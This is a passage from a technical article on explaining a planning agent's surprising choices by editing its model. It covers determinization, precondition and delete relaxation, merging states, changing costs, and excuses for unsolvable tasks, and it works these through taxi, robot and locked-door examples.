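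| g-tire | a flat tyre with no spare strands the car | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

The ztravel problem resembles the robot's lift. Each action has a second step that produces the actual effect, and this step has a very small chance of success, so the agent has to repeat it. The most-likely-outcome edit keeps only the failure, so the winning program, using this edit, found no plan. The all-outcomes version of the program planned as if the step would work, tried again whenever it didn't, and succeeded every time.

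Both versions did well on most of the block-stacking problems, where the most likely outcome is the intended one and a failure only leaves a block on the table. Removing chance changes little about what a good agent does in these problems, so an explainer who tried it would probably find that the agent's behavior was still surprising.

The all-outcomes version sometimes relied on failures. An attempt to pick up a block may fail and leave it on the table, and putting it there deliberately would take two actions. Yoon and colleagues suspect that FF used these failures as shortcuts, which would explain why it found plans faster in the all-outcomes model on some large problems. An agent that planned to drop things would puzzle an observer. On the 2006 version of block stacking, the all-outcomes program needed about 73 actions per successful attempt, compared with about 37 for the planner that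 solved every problem.

FF-Replan did not enter the 2006 competition, but when tested on the competition's problems, the all-outcomes version had a higher success rate than the official winner in eight of the nine domains. Yoon and colleagues attribute this largely to the problems, most of which did not test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty. The exploding blocks were easier to handle than in 2004. In one driving domain with flat tyres, many problems needed no careful choice of route, and on some that did, FF-Replan seemed to succeed by luck.

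These results are dated. The 2008 winner, RFF, still planned in a determinized model, but kept adding partial plans until they covered the states the agent was likely to reach. Gimelfarb, Taitler and Sanner (2024) report in *JaxPlan and GurobiPlan* that PROST, which searches a tree of possible futures, won in 2011 and 2014. They leave FF-Replan out of their tests because it cannot handle the newer competition problems, but they still regard determinizing and replanning as a strong baseline.

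One of their planners, GurobiPlan, removes chance by replacing each random quantity with its mean. If the robot's model recorded progress up the hill as a number, and each try at the lift added to it, every try would take the robot a tenth of the way. The lift would cost 10 and the bridge 12, as in the true model, and the robot would take the road. Because this edit keeps the average effect of chance, it approximates the true model well here but is useless for explaining why the observer expected something else.

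### Dead ends

FF-Replan did worst where an action could lead to a dead end, a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal, even by replanning. The most-likely-outcome edit usually removes dead ends from the model, so the planner doesn't try to avoid them. The all-outcomes edit keeps them, but the planner can always choose the outcome that avoids them. In the g-tire problem, one route has spare tyres and the other has none. Both versions of FF-Replan reached the goal in only 7 of 30 attempts, while one competitor reached it in all 30.

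Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, asked which problems require a planner to reason about probabilities, and called them "probabilistically interesting". The article *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) summarises their conditions. More than one path must lead to the goal, and the agent's choices must affect which path it takes. At some point, the agent must also have two choices that could both still lead to the goal, one of which is less likely to lead to a dead end.

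One example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the person calls for help, someone will put the ladder back. Climbing down without it is quicker but carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall. The most-likely-outcome edit keeps only the safe descent, which has a 60% probability. The all-outcomes edit keeps both outcomes and lets the climber choose the safe one. In both models the climber skips the call for help, so either model fits an observer who asks why the person is shouting instead of climbing.

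The robot on the hill doesn't meet the last condition, because it reaches the house even if it falls into the stream. Planning without chance still raises its cost from 9 to 10 or 12. At least as the summary states them, the conditions identify problems where ignoring chance can keep the agent from reaching its goal, but miss some where it only raises the cost. Either effect may well surprise an observer.

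Little and Thiébaux also describe a version of the all-outcomes edit that gets the climber to call for help. It replaces the cost of each outcome with the negative logarithm of its probability. Adding these costs along a plan corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the lowest-cost plan is the one whose outcomes are most likely to all occur. The unaided descent has a cost of $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$, compared with 0 for the safe way down.

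For the robot, this edit gives a cost of 0 for the road, 0.22 for the bridge and 2.30 for the lift. The robot takes the road, and would do so even if the road's true cost were 900. The edit removes the original costs along with chance, so a match wouldn't show whether the observer had overlooked risk or expected the robot to ignore costs. The proof that all-outcomes costs never exceed the true optimum doesn't apply either, because it requires the original costs.

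Even a probabilistically interesting problem can have a determinization that works well. In the triangle tireworld, a car has to cross a triangular network of roads and may get a flat tyre on any move. Only one route has a spare at every stop. In their 2019 experiments, Pineda and Zilberstein gave a planner 50 attempts at each of ten such problems. Using a determinization in which tyres never go flat, the planner succeeded 30, 10 and 4 times on the three smallest problems and never on the other seven. Using one in which every move causes a flat tyre, it succeeded every time on the first nine problems and 28 times on the tenth, where it ran out of time.

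Falsely assuming that every tyre will burst leads to the right route, even though Pineda and Zilberstein describe a tyre staying intact as more likely. The same pessimism works badly on the racetrack. Their 2017 paper therefore describes a program that learns which outcome to keep by trying the alternatives on small problems and reusing the best one on larger problems of the same type. An explainer can't choose an edit this way, because the edit must match the outcomes the observer had in mind, even if they lead to a very bad plan.

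The tireworld also shows that a match can come from a false belief that happens to lead to the right action. Someone who expects every tyre to burst will not be surprised by the car's route, so there will be nothing to explain. The error will show only in another situation, such as a short trip on which the car sensibly ignores the risk.

### Knowing the future without choosing it

In the all-outcomes model, the agent chooses the outcome of each action. Yoon and colleagues discuss a less optimistic method, hindsight optimization, in which the agent knows the outcomes in advance but cannot choose them. The program draws a random number for each future time step, which fixes the outcome of whatever action the agent takes at that step. It then solves the resulting deterministic problem and records the first action of the solution. It repeats this many times with new random numbers, and the agent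 carries out the action recorded most often.

The robot on the hill would still choose badly. The bridge is the lowest-cost way up in every future where it holds on the first attempt and the lift would fail on its first four tries. If the draws for the bridge and the lift are independent, this happens with probability $0.8 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.52$, so the bridge wins the vote even though its expected cost is 12.

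If the program averages the costs instead of counting votes, the robot chooses the lift. The average cost is 9 for the road and 12 for the bridge. After one failed try at the lift, a robot that knew the future could cross the bridge for 4 if it was going to hold and otherwise take the road for 9, for an average of 5. Starting with the lift therefore seems to cost at most 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, but this estimate depends on knowledge that the robot never gets. The robot tries the lift, repeats the calculation after each failure and tries again, so its actual cost is 10 on average.

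Even so, Yoon, Fern and colleagues (2008) report in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* that their hindsight optimization planner beat FF-Replan on many problems. They also give conditions under which hindsight optimization is sure to be effective at reaching the goal, and examples where it goes wrong.

A related edit may help when observers judge a decision after seeing the outcome. For example, someone might watch another robot cross the bridge safely and ask why the delivery robot took the road. The explainer can fix the outcome of the crossing at what happened and recompute the choice. If the robot now takes the bridge, the observer may already know that robots can fall, but be judging the decision by information that nobody had when the robot set out.

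Another method, policy rollout, avoids the low estimates of hindsight optimization by simulating whole runs with the true probabilities. The program starts runs with each available action, lets FF-Replan choose all the later actions until the robot reaches the goal or a time limit, and averages the costs over many runs. With the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan, the average cost is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 for the lift, 12 for the bridge and 9 for the road, so the robot takes the road. Yoon and colleagues tried a prototype on the exploding blocks of 2006, and it did significantly better than FF-Replan alone.

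### When one action becomes thousands

The all-outcomes edit can make a model much larger. An action with ten independent yes-or-no effects has 2^10 = 1,024 possible outcomes, and the usual method creates a separate action for each. An explainer has to recompute the agent's behaviour after every edit, and an agent that learns by trial and error would have to try all the new actions.

Keller and Eyerich avoid this by splitting the action into a sequence of small steps, each of which settles one uncertain effect. The number of new actions then grows polynomially with the number of uncertain effects instead of exponentially. For ten yes-or-no effects, they need about 20 small actions, two for each effect, instead of 1,024 large ones. An extra state variable ensures that the agent completes the steps in order and does nothing else in between.

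They tested both methods on a route-planning problem in which a traveller discovers whether a road is blocked only on reaching one end of it, so arriving at a junction settles several uncertain facts at once. On a map with 100 junctions, the original model had 568 actions, the usual determinization had 55,160, and theirs had 7,348. The actions in their version were also simpler, averaging 3.7 effects each instead of 23.7.

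Splitting actions this way also makes it easier to compare the agent's choice with the observer's expectation. The general form of Keller and Eyerich's construction splits each original action into an opening step, which has the original precondition and full cost, and later zero-cost steps that determine the outcome. "Roll the die" then has a single counterpart again, which the explainer can compare directly with the action the observer expected.

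## Dropping or adding preconditions and effects

Even where chance plays no part, an observer can be wrong about the rules of an action: when the agent may take it, or what it changes. Finkelstein and colleagues describe three edits for such mistakes. Precondition relaxation drops some of an action's preconditions. Precondition addition puts in new ones, such as a rule that the observer wrongly believes in. Delete relaxation drops some of the effects that make facts false. For an action $o$ and a set of facts $X$, the edited actions are

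$$\begin{aligned}
\text{precondition relaxation:}\quad & (pre(o) \setminus X,\ add(o),\ del(o)) \\
\text{precondition addition:}\quad & (pre(o) \cup X,\ add(o),\ del(o)) \\
\text{delete relaxation:}\quad & (pre(o),\ add(o),\ del(o) \setminus X)
\end{aligned}$$

The taxi from the first example can move from square $x$ to a neighbouring square $y$ if it is at $x$, no wall separates the squares, and the tank holds at least 1 unit of fuel. The move adds the fact that the taxi is at $y$, deletes the fact that it is at $x$, and uses 1 unit of fuel. Fuel is a number, so it can't appear on a delete list. In *The Metric-FF Planning System*, Hoffmann (2011) extended delete relaxation to numbers by ignoring every effect that lowers one.

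The table shows what each edit to "move" does to the taxi that starts with 6 units.

| Edit to "move" | Fuel needed | Fuel afterwards | Taxi still at $x$? | Lowest cost | First move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | one less | no | 16 | towards the station |
| Drop the fuel precondition | none | one less | no | 11 | towards the passenger |
| Add a precondition of 2 units | 2 | one less | no | 16 | towards the station |
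| Ignore fuel consumption | 1 | unchanged | no | 11 | towards the passenger |
| Ignore leaving the old square | 1 | one less | yes | 14 | either |
| Ignore both | 1 | unchanged | yes | 11 | towards the passenger |

The taxi still burns fuel after the fuel precondition is dropped, so its gauge reads −3 when it arrives. This is harmless here because no other action depends on the gauge.

### The agent's old plan survives

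Dropping preconditions never raises the optimal cost in a model without chance. To prove this, take an optimal plan $\pi = \langle a_1, \dots, a_n \rangle$ in the original model $M$, and let $M'$ be the same model with some preconditions dropped. Both models start in the same state. Whenever a state satisfies all the preconditions of $a_i$ in $M$, it also satisfies the shorter list in $M'$. The effects are the same, so $a_i$ leads to the same next state in both models. The whole plan therefore passes through the same states in $M'$, reaches the goal and costs what it did before. The best plan in $M'$ costs no more than this one:

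$$C^*(M') \le c(\pi) = C^*(M)$$

The argument works for any plan that the agent could carry out in $M$, whether or not it was optimal. Suppose the observer expected a complete plan $\pi_f$ that the agent could have carried out, but that costs more than the agent's plan $\pi$. Both plans still work in $M'$, at their old costs, so

$$c(\pi_f) > c(\pi) \ge C^*(M')$$

and $\pi_f$ is not optimal in $M'$. This is true however many preconditions the explainer drops.

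For example, suppose the taxi starts with 9 units of fuel instead of 6. It drives straight to the passenger and on to the destination at a cost of 11, and arrives with an empty tank. The observer expected it to refuel first, at a cost of 16. Even if the explainer removes the wall, the need for fuel or both, the direct plan will still cost at most 11, so the taxi will never choose a plan that costs 16.

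The same two results hold for delete relaxation as long as no precondition or goal requires a fact to be false. Each state in the edited model then contains every fact that was true at that point in the original, and perhaps more, so each action still has everything it needs. Hoffmann proves that every real plan is also a plan for the relaxed task, and calls this property admissibility.

The proof relies on explicit preconditions. In a model where an action that can't succeed changes nothing, a robot without a "wait" action may pass the time until a door opens by driving against a wall. If the explainer removes the wall, the same command sends the robot into the next room, and getting through the door may take longer than before. This matters in practice because Finkelstein and colleagues had no explicit preconditions for three of their test environments, including the taxi, so they had to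 learn transition probabilities first and work from those.

### Matching the edit to the expectation

If the agent could not have carried out the expected plan, the explainer needs to drop every precondition that fails in it. Suppose the observer of the taxi with 6 units of fuel expected it to take 2 moves to the passenger and 5 more to the destination, for a total cost of 9. The wall blocks this plan, and even without the wall, the taxi would run out of fuel one move short of the destination. The explainer has to drop both the wall and fuel preconditions to make the plan possible, and the plan is then optimal.

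Making a plan possible isn't always enough, because it may still have a higher cost than another plan. With only the wall removed, the taxi could fetch the passenger first and then refuel, but that plan still has a higher cost than refuelling first. If an observer expected the taxi to fetch the passenger first, dropping more preconditions can't help, because the expected plan is already possible.

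If the expected plan is already possible but costs more than the agent's plan, the edit should make the agent's plan impossible or more costly. For the taxi that starts with 9 units of fuel, it is enough to require at least 2 units before every move. The direct plan then fails at the last move, when only 1 unit is left, and refuelling first becomes the best plan, at a cost of 16. The observer may believe that taxis have to keep a unit in reserve. Adding a cost of more than 5 for arriving with an empty tank would produce the same plan. A stricter precondition of at least 3 units before every move would prevent the taxi from reaching the destination with the passenger at all.

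*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) divides the observer's proposals, called foils, in the same way. Its example is a modified version of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent's plan costs 20 and includes a jump over a skull. If the user asks why the agent doesn't just walk left, the system answers that the agent can move left only if there is no skull on the left. If the user asks why it doesn't attack the skull, an action the researchers added to the game, the system answers that attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500.

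These answers explain less than an edit that reproduces the expected behaviour. For a plan that can't work, Sreedharan and colleagues explain only the first action that fails and give one missing precondition. An observer who expected the taxi to finish in 9 actions would learn about the wall but not the fuel. One obstacle is enough to show that a plan is impossible, and the user can ask again, but the first answer corrects only one of the two mistakes behind the observer's expectation.

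For a plan that costs too much, the system describes the costs in the agent's model, which doesn't contain rules that only the observer believes in. An observer who thinks taxis must keep a unit of fuel in reserve would learn that refuelling first costs 16 and driving straight there costs 11, but would still think that doing so is against the rules. Precondition addition can uncover this imaginary rule. Finkelstein and colleagues define this edit but did not include it among the five kinds they tested. The mistaken observers they describe in those tests had missed facts rather than made up rules.

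### Choosing which precondition to add

An explainer could drop only three preconditions from the taxi's "move", but could add any fact in the model as a new one. Lin, Grastien and colleagues (2025), in *Told You That Will Not Work*, look for such changes to help people correct faulty planning models. The modeller supplies plans that should work, plans that should fail, and the action at which each failure should occur. Each repair adds or removes one precondition or effect, and the program searches for the smallest set of repairs that makes every plan behave as the modeller specified. The researchers prove that deciding whether a given number of repairs is enough is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The problem remains NP-complete even if the modeller supplies only plans that should fail and writes out each action separately.

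An explainer could use the same program by entering the observer's plan as one that should work and the agent's plan as one that should fail, but the repaired model might still allow another plan that costs less than the observer's. The explainer would have to check for such plans and add them to the plans that should fail, perhaps many times. Pozanco and colleagues list other methods for directly making a given plan optimal, some by editing preconditions and effects and others by editing costs.

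A program that can add any precondition may add absurd ones. The algorithms in *Planning Task Shielding* (2026), which change a task so that it no longer has a solution, sometimes required a block to be on top of itself before an action could take place. In another case, they allowed a satellite to calibrate an instrument only if the instrument was already calibrated, though it could only become calibrated through that action. Either precondition has the same effect as deleting the action. Used as an explanation, it would attribute to the observer a belief that nobody holds. The paper's remedy is to restrict the list of allowed changes, as Finkelstein and colleagues do with their fixed set of transforms.

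### When the observer expected only the first move

The argument that rules out relaxations for a high-cost plan applies only if the observer expected a complete plan. An observer might instead have expected only that the taxi would start towards the passenger. With 6 units of fuel, the taxi can do this even in the original model. It can drive one square towards the passenger, turn round, refuel and then finish the job, at a cost of 18. No relaxation will make this plan optimal, but none has to, because any plan with the same first move matches the observer's expectation.

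Let $Q_M(a)$ be the minimum cost of a plan in model $M$ that begins with action $a$. By the same argument as before, dropping preconditions can't raise this cost for any first action, but it can lower it much more for one action than for another. Removing the fuel requirement lowers the minimum cost from 18 to 11 for plans that start towards the passenger, but only from 16 to 13 for plans that start towards the station. In the second case, the taxi can now drive one square west, turn round and go straight to the passenger. The taxi's best first move is therefore towards the station in the original model and towards the passenger in the relaxed one.

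An explainer who knows only the expected first move therefore can't rule out a relaxation by pointing to a high-cost plan that starts with that move. As the expectation covers more states, fewer plans agree with it. If it covers every state from the start to the goal, it amounts to a complete plan, and the argument applies again.

### What planners wanted from delete relaxation

Finkelstein and colleagues take delete relaxation from the FF planner that Hoffmann and Nebel described in 2001. Hoffmann traces the idea to McDermott in 1996 and to Bonet, Loerincs and Geffner in 1997, who proposed it independently. Their planners, like FF, used it to estimate distances to the goal.

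FF improved the way planners used the relaxed task. Suppose a robot has to open a box and take out a pen and a ring, which takes three actions. HSP, an earlier planner by Bonet and Geffner, estimated the distance to each goal separately and added the results, so it counted opening the box twice and got 4. FF built a plan for the relaxed task and counted its actions, which gave 3. The approach spread quickly, and *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* reports that 12 of the 13 planners that competed in 2004 without guaranteeing optimal plans used some form of relaxed plan.

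FF doesn't look for the shortest relaxed plan, because finding it is NP-hard, and it orders some actions arbitrarily. This is good enough for a planner that only uses the relaxed plan to compute a heuristic estimate. An explainer that has to show what the agent would do first must solve the relaxed task properly, and so loses much of the speed that made delete relaxation attractive.

### Two edits that match equally well

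If the explainer ignores fuel consumption, the taxi drives straight to the passenger and takes the same eleven actions as it does without the fuel precondition. Each edit changes one element of the model, so counting edits doesn't distinguish them either. A case where the two edits lead to different behaviour, such as a taxi that starts with an empty tank, would distinguish them.

The difference hardly matters to a taxi passenger. It matters more when a robot has to unlock two doors with keys that break after one use. Suppose the robot fetches a second key before going to the first door, but the observer expected it to go straight there. If the explainer gets the expected plan by dropping the requirement for a key, that suggests the observer didn't know the doors were locked. If the explainer gets it by keeping the requirement but ignoring that keys break, that suggests the observer knew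 about the locks but thought one key would do. Each explanation would be useless to an observer who had made the other mistake.

### Two taxis on one square

Finkelstein and colleagues also apply these edits to several agents in the same environment. In their example, a taxi can't enter a square that another taxi occupies, and the observer may not know this.

Suppose a taxi is 3 moves from its passenger along a narrow street, but a second taxi is parked in the way. The first taxi takes a 7-move route around it, although the observer expected it to drive straight ahead. The explainer drops the precondition that the next square must be empty, and in the edited model the taxi drives straight through the parked one, which matches the route the observer expected. The match suggests that the observer didn't know that two taxis can't share a square. However, the observer may have known this but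 not noticed the parked taxi, or may have expected it to move out of the way.

The parked taxi may also behave differently after the edit. Finkelstein and colleagues study teams of agents that share a goal, with experiments that include two agents pushing boxes and several taxis carrying several passengers. If the whole team learns again in the edited environment, the parked taxi may no longer wait in the street. The first taxi could then take the short route without ever sharing a square with it, and the explainer would have to look at both taxis' behaviour to notice this.

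A different observer might believe that taxis must always keep a free square between them, and be surprised to see two taxis drive nose to tail. If the observer expected a complete but slower route for each taxi, no relaxation will produce it. The explainer would have to add the rule to the taxis' preconditions.

### A taxi that is everywhere it has been

Delete relaxation can have side effects that nobody would include in an explanation. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) describes it as letting each state variable hold several values at once. The taxi is then on every square it has visited, and after the pick-up the passenger is both in the taxi and waiting at the kerb.

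Suppose the explainer ignores only the effect that removes the taxi from its old square. Return trips are then free, though driving still uses fuel. The taxi can use 4 units to reach and pick up the passenger. It is also still at its starting square, so it can use its last 2 units to drive from there to the station. After refuelling, it continues from the passenger's square to the destination. This plan costs 14, the same as refuelling first. If the taxi happens to break the tie by going to the passenger first, the edit produces the first move that the observer expected.

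Taken literally, the explanation would mean the observer didn't know that a taxi leaves a square when it drives away. The observer more likely forgot to count the drive back to the station, which is a mistake in reasoning. If the explainer ignores both of the move's deletions at once, the cost falls to 11 and the first move also matches, but ignoring fuel consumption alone gives the same result. Dropping one effect at a time keeps the absurd claim about the taxi's location out of the explanation.

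Delete relaxation can make a task harder if some condition requires a fact to be false. Suppose the modeller writes the collision rule as "the next square is not occupied". Each move makes the new square occupied and the old one free. If the explainer ignores the effect that frees the old square, every square that a taxi has crossed stays occupied, and the taxis gradually block the town. If the modeller instead writes "the next square is empty", the same edit leaves a square marked as empty after a taxi drives onto it, so taxis can share squares. The result of the edit therefore depends on how the modeller wrote the rule, even though both models describe the same town.

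Planners such as FF avoid the traffic jam by rewriting the task first. For each fact that some condition requires to be false, they add an opposite fact, such as "not occupied" for "occupied". After the relaxation, both can be true of the same square. This lets the taxis move freely, but a person who asked whether such a square was occupied would be told both yes and no.

Numeric variables cause the same difficulty. Ignoring every decrease makes a task easier only if higher values are always at least as good, a condition that Hoffmann calls monotonicity. The taxi's fuel meets this condition, so ignoring fuel consumption let the taxi drive straight to its passenger. The condition fails for an aircraft that must burn some of its fuel before it is light enough to land, because the aircraft can never land if the explainer ignores fuel consumption.

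## Merging states and changing starting facts, costs, goals or constraints

An observer who knows every rule of the taxi's actions can still be surprised by where it goes, because they may think the tank is fuller than it is or not know how far the passenger is travelling. Pozanco and colleagues sort changes to a planning task by whether they affect the vocabulary of facts, the actions (including their preconditions, effects and costs), the starting state or the goal. Researchers rarely change the vocabulary, and Pozanco and colleagues found very few systems that combine two or more kinds of change.

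The table applies several edits to the taxi that starts with 6 units of fuel. Its observer expected it to head for the passenger.

| Edit | Lowest cost | First move |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | towards the station |
| Merge all fuel levels, with equal weights | 11.75 | towards the passenger |
| Start with 9 units of fuel | 11 | towards the passenger |
| Make refuelling cost 100 | 115 | towards the station |
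| Ask only for a pick-up, not a delivery | 5 | towards the passenger |
| Require the pick-up to come before any refuelling | no plan | none |
| Require the first move to be towards the passenger | 18 | towards the passenger |

### Merging states

If the observer doesn't know that the taxi has a fuel level, the explainer can merge all the states that differ only in fuel. The merged state needs its own rewards and outcome probabilities, but the original states may disagree about both. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, deal with this by taking a weighted average. The state mapping $\phi$ now sends several original states to one merged state $z$, and each original state $s$ gets a weight $w(s)$. The weights within a merged state add up to 1. The new rewards and probabilities are

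$$R_{\text{new}}(z, a) = \sum_{\phi(s) = z} w(s)\, R(s, a)$$

$$P_{\text{new}}(z' \mid z, a) = \sum_{\phi(s) = z} w(s) \sum_{\phi(s') = z'} P(s' \mid s, a)$$

where $\phi(s) = z$ under a sum means that the sum covers every original state merged into $z$. Finkelstein and colleagues include this transform among their edits and mention ignoring the taxi's fuel level as an example.

The gauge has 13 levels, from 0 to 12, so equal weights are 1/13 each. Suppose an attempt to move with an empty tank costs 1 and changes nothing. A move succeeds from 12 of the 13 levels, so in the merged model it succeeds with probability 12/13 and takes 13/12 attempts on average. The direct trip needs 9 moves, a pick-up and a drop-off, so its expected cost is 9 × 13/12 + 2 = 11.75.

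Dropping the fuel precondition gave a cost of 11 and the same route, but it means a taxi can always move. In the merged model, every taxi fails to move about once in 13 attempts and may well succeed on the next attempt. A real taxi with an empty tank stays where it is however often the driver tries. The merged model can't represent this because it doesn't record that the last attempt failed.

The result also depends on how the explainer weights the fuel levels, and an observer who has never thought about fuel has no opinion on which weights are right. If all the weight is on any level above zero, every move succeeds, as it does without the precondition, but if all the weight is on zero, the taxi never moves.

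Averaging works better when the agent meets the merged fact only once. Suppose the delivery robot can reach a house by a road costing 9 or by a bridge costing 4, where a fall adds 40. The chance of a fall is 5% when the bridge is dry and 35% when it is icy, and the robot can detect ice. On a dry day the bridge has an expected cost of 4 + 0.05 × 40 = 6, so the robot crosses it. An observer who doesn't know about the ice detector, and thinks that half of all days are icy, expects it to take the road. Merging dry and icy days with equal weights gives a 20% chance of a fall and an expected cost of 12, so the robot in the merged model takes the road, as the observer expected. The explanation is that the real robot can tell when the bridge is icy. Here the weights represent how often the observer thinks there is ice. If the observer thought that fewer than a quarter of days were icy, they would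 have expected the robot to take the bridge.

Merging states is also different from hiding the fuel gauge from a taxi that still uses fuel. Suppose the taxi follows a fixed rule based only on its square and whether the passenger is aboard. If the rule is to refuel at the station, the taxi will refuel forever, because everything it can observe stays the same after the first refill. If the rule is to drive straight to the passenger, the taxi will run out of fuel before reaching the destination. A learning agent retrained in the original environment with a fact hidden may therefore behave quite differently from what the averaged model predicts.

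Researchers usually merge states to make learning faster. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, for example, studies how to carry merged states from one task to another so that an agent finds the optimal policy sooner. A merge is good for this purpose if it leaves the best behaviour unchanged, as when it combines states that differ only in the colour of a taxi the agent drives. Such a merge doesn't help an explainer, because the agent would still do whatever surprised the observer.

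### Changing costs

People can agree on the facts but have different priorities. Krarup and colleagues cite Smith's (2012) argument that questions about mission plans often arise because users' preferences differ from the planner's. An explainer can test for this by editing the costs in the model.

Return to the bridge with its 20% chance of a fall, and suppose the observer thinks that a fall adds a cost of $c$ instead of 40. The robot prefers the bridge to the road when

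$$4 + 0.2c < 9$$

which means that $c$ must be below 25. This threshold is more useful than a single edit that happens to work. The explainer can tell the observer that the bridge would make sense only if a fall cost less than 25, and the observer can compare this with their own estimate.

If the observer may also be wrong about the chance of a fall, $p$, the condition becomes $pc < 5$. The observer's expectation about the bridge therefore constrains only the product of $p$ and $c$. They will expect the robot to take the bridge if they believe either that a fall costs 20 or that the robot falls only 10% of the time. A choice that doesn't involve chance can distinguish these two mistakes. Suppose another robot can wade through the stream, which is certain to cost it 40, or take a detour that costs 30. An observer who thinks that getting wet costs only 20 will expect it to wade, while one who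 only underestimates the risk on the bridge will expect the detour.

Raising the cost of the road has a different effect from lowering the cost of a fall. Once the road costs more than 10, the robot takes the lift, which costs 10, rather than the bridge, which costs 12. If an explainer edits the cost of what the agent did instead of the cost of what the observer expected, the agent may choose a third option.

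Changing costs can't make an impossible plan possible. Even if refuelling costs 100, the taxi with 6 units of fuel still drives to the station, because it has no other way to finish the job.

They can also fail when both plans are possible, as with the taxi that starts with 9 units and doesn't refuel, although the observer expected it to. The observer's plan contains everything in the direct plan, plus four more moves and a refill. If all moves cost the same and no action has a negative cost, the observer's plan can never have the lower total cost. The extra actions cost 5, so the explainer could give the taxi a bonus of more than 5 for each refill. But the taxi could then keep lowering its total cost by staying at the station and refilling again, so the model would no longer have an optimal plan. Giving the bonus only once avoids this.

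### Excuses for tasks that have no solution

Sometimes an agent surprises people by doing nothing, because it can't find a plan. In *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010) describe a way for the agent to report what would have to be different for a plan to exist. They had worked on a household robot whose sensors often failed. If its camera missed an object on a table, the planner couldn't find a plan for any order that involved that object.

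An excuse changes the starting facts so that a plan exists, and may also add new objects. Göbelbecker and colleagues acknowledge that a missing action, such as one for unlocking doors, may sometimes be the better explanation. They do not change the actions because there are far more ways to do that than to change the starting facts.

In the main example, a robot in room 0 has to reach room 1. Door 1 leads to room 1 and door 2 leads to room 2, and both are locked. The key to door 1 is in room 2, and the key to door 2 is in room 1. Many changes would help. Door 1 could be unlocked, the robot could already hold the key to door 1, either key could be in room 0, or there could be a spare key.

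The simplest change would be to start the robot in room 1. This would make the task solvable but explain nothing, so the definition forbids changes to any fact that could complete the goal, which here rules out any change to the robot's position. The rule occasionally forbids a sensible excuse. If someone orders a robot to a room in another building, and nothing connects the buildings, the robot can't give being in the wrong building as its excuse.

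Göbelbecker and colleagues then narrow the remaining excuses to the acceptable ones, which contain no superfluous changes. Moving both keys to room 0 is not acceptable, because moving either one would be enough.

A good excuse addresses the root cause of the problem. If door 1 were unlocked, the robot could walk in, but if door 2 had been open, the robot could have fetched key 1 from room 2 and unlocked door 1 itself. An open door 2 is therefore the better excuse. To find a better excuse, the program takes the plan that works under the first one, lists the starting facts the plan needs, and looks for an excuse that would let the agent bring those facts about. It repeats this until it can find no earlier excuse.

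The search for root causes can also be circular. If door 2 were open, the robot could eventually get key 2, and if it held key 2, it could open door 2. Göbelbecker and colleagues compare this to the children's song "There's a Hole in the Bucket" and count either change as a good excuse. Among good excuses, the perfect ones have the lowest total cost, based on what the modeller assigns as the cost of changing each fact.

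The preference for root causes suits someone debugging the task, but someone standing at door 1 with a key may find it more useful to hear that the door is locked.

#### How hard excuses are to find

If an excuse may add any number of new objects, no algorithm can always decide whether one exists, at least for planning tasks whose actions apply to whole classes of objects. The proof uses the new objects as the memory cells of a general-purpose computer, so deciding whether an excuse exists would mean deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. If the number of new objects may grow only polynomially with the size of the task, finding an excuse is exactly as hard as planning, in terms of complexity class. A program could guess an excuse and then check whether the changed task has a solution. Guessing adds no power here because these complexity classes limit memory instead of time.

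Göbelbecker and colleagues find excuses with an ordinary planner. They add actions that change the starting facts and allow the planner to use them only before its first real action. They give these actions such high costs that an optimal plan makes no more changes than necessary. The changes at the start of the resulting plan are the excuse.

The test used tasks from planning competitions, made unsolvable by deleting random facts or necessary objects. The deletions were made in four rounds, so each version had more missing than the last. Changing a fact cost 1 and filling in a missing value cost 0.5. On one parcel-delivery task after the fourth round, a quick search found an excuse with a cost of 5.5 in about one second. An optimal search found one with a cost of 4.5 but took 29 minutes, and it found nothing within the 30-minute limit on the larger parcel-delivery tasks.

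The experiments also included larger versions of the locked rooms, with doors and keys arranged in a circle. The optimal search found an excuse with a single change for up to 12 rooms, taking about 20 minutes for 12. The quick search reached 16 rooms, but from 6 rooms onwards it gave an excuse with two changes where one would have been enough. The experiments measured only running times and the costs of the excuses, not whether people found the excuses helpful.

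#### Starting facts and goals in the taxi example

The taxi with 6 units of fuel has a plan, so it needs no excuse. Its observer had in mind a different plan that doesn't work, and the explainer can look for starting facts that would make it work. With 7 or 8 units the taxi would still have to refuel first, but with 9 it could drive straight to the passenger and on to the destination. The observer may therefore have thought the tank held at least 9 units.

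Dropping the fuel precondition produced the same route, so the explainer needs another case to decide between the two explanations, such as a trip of more than 12 moves. Someone who thinks the tank is full would expect the taxi to refuel on the way, while someone who doesn't know about fuel would not.

A change to the goal would also explain the surprise. If the taxi only had to pick the passenger up, it would go straight there at a cost of 5. It would also go straight there if it had to deliver the passenger no more than 2 moves further on, because 6 units would be enough. Göbelbecker and colleagues have good reason not to weaken the goal in an excuse, since the person who gave the order knows what they asked for. But someone watching the taxi may not know how far the passenger is going, so an explainer who follows the same rule could miss the right explanation.

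### Changes that allow or guarantee a property

*Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (Gigante, Leofante and Micheli, 2025) allows changes to the starting facts, the goal or the preconditions. The user states a property that a plan should have, using a logic that can express conditions such as "eventually" and "until". An existential scenario is the task closest to the original that has at least one plan with the property. A universal scenario is the closest task that has a plan and in which every plan has the property.

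In their example, a truck has to take meat to a butcher and coffee to a coffee shop. The truck and the goods are at a depot, but the driver is at the coffee shop and can't walk to the depot, so the task has no solution. An existential scenario makes it solvable by starting the driver at the depot. The user may then ask what it would take for the truck to visit the coffee shop before the butcher. No road leads from the coffee shop to the butcher, so the scenario weakens the precondition for driving to allow that trip. If the user wants the truck to return to the depot in every plan, a universal scenario adds the return to the goal.

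A user cannot learn from either kind of scenario what the agent would choose. In the taxi example, the existential scenario for "the first move is towards the passenger" is the unchanged original task, because the taxi can already start that way and turn back to refuel, although it has no reason to.

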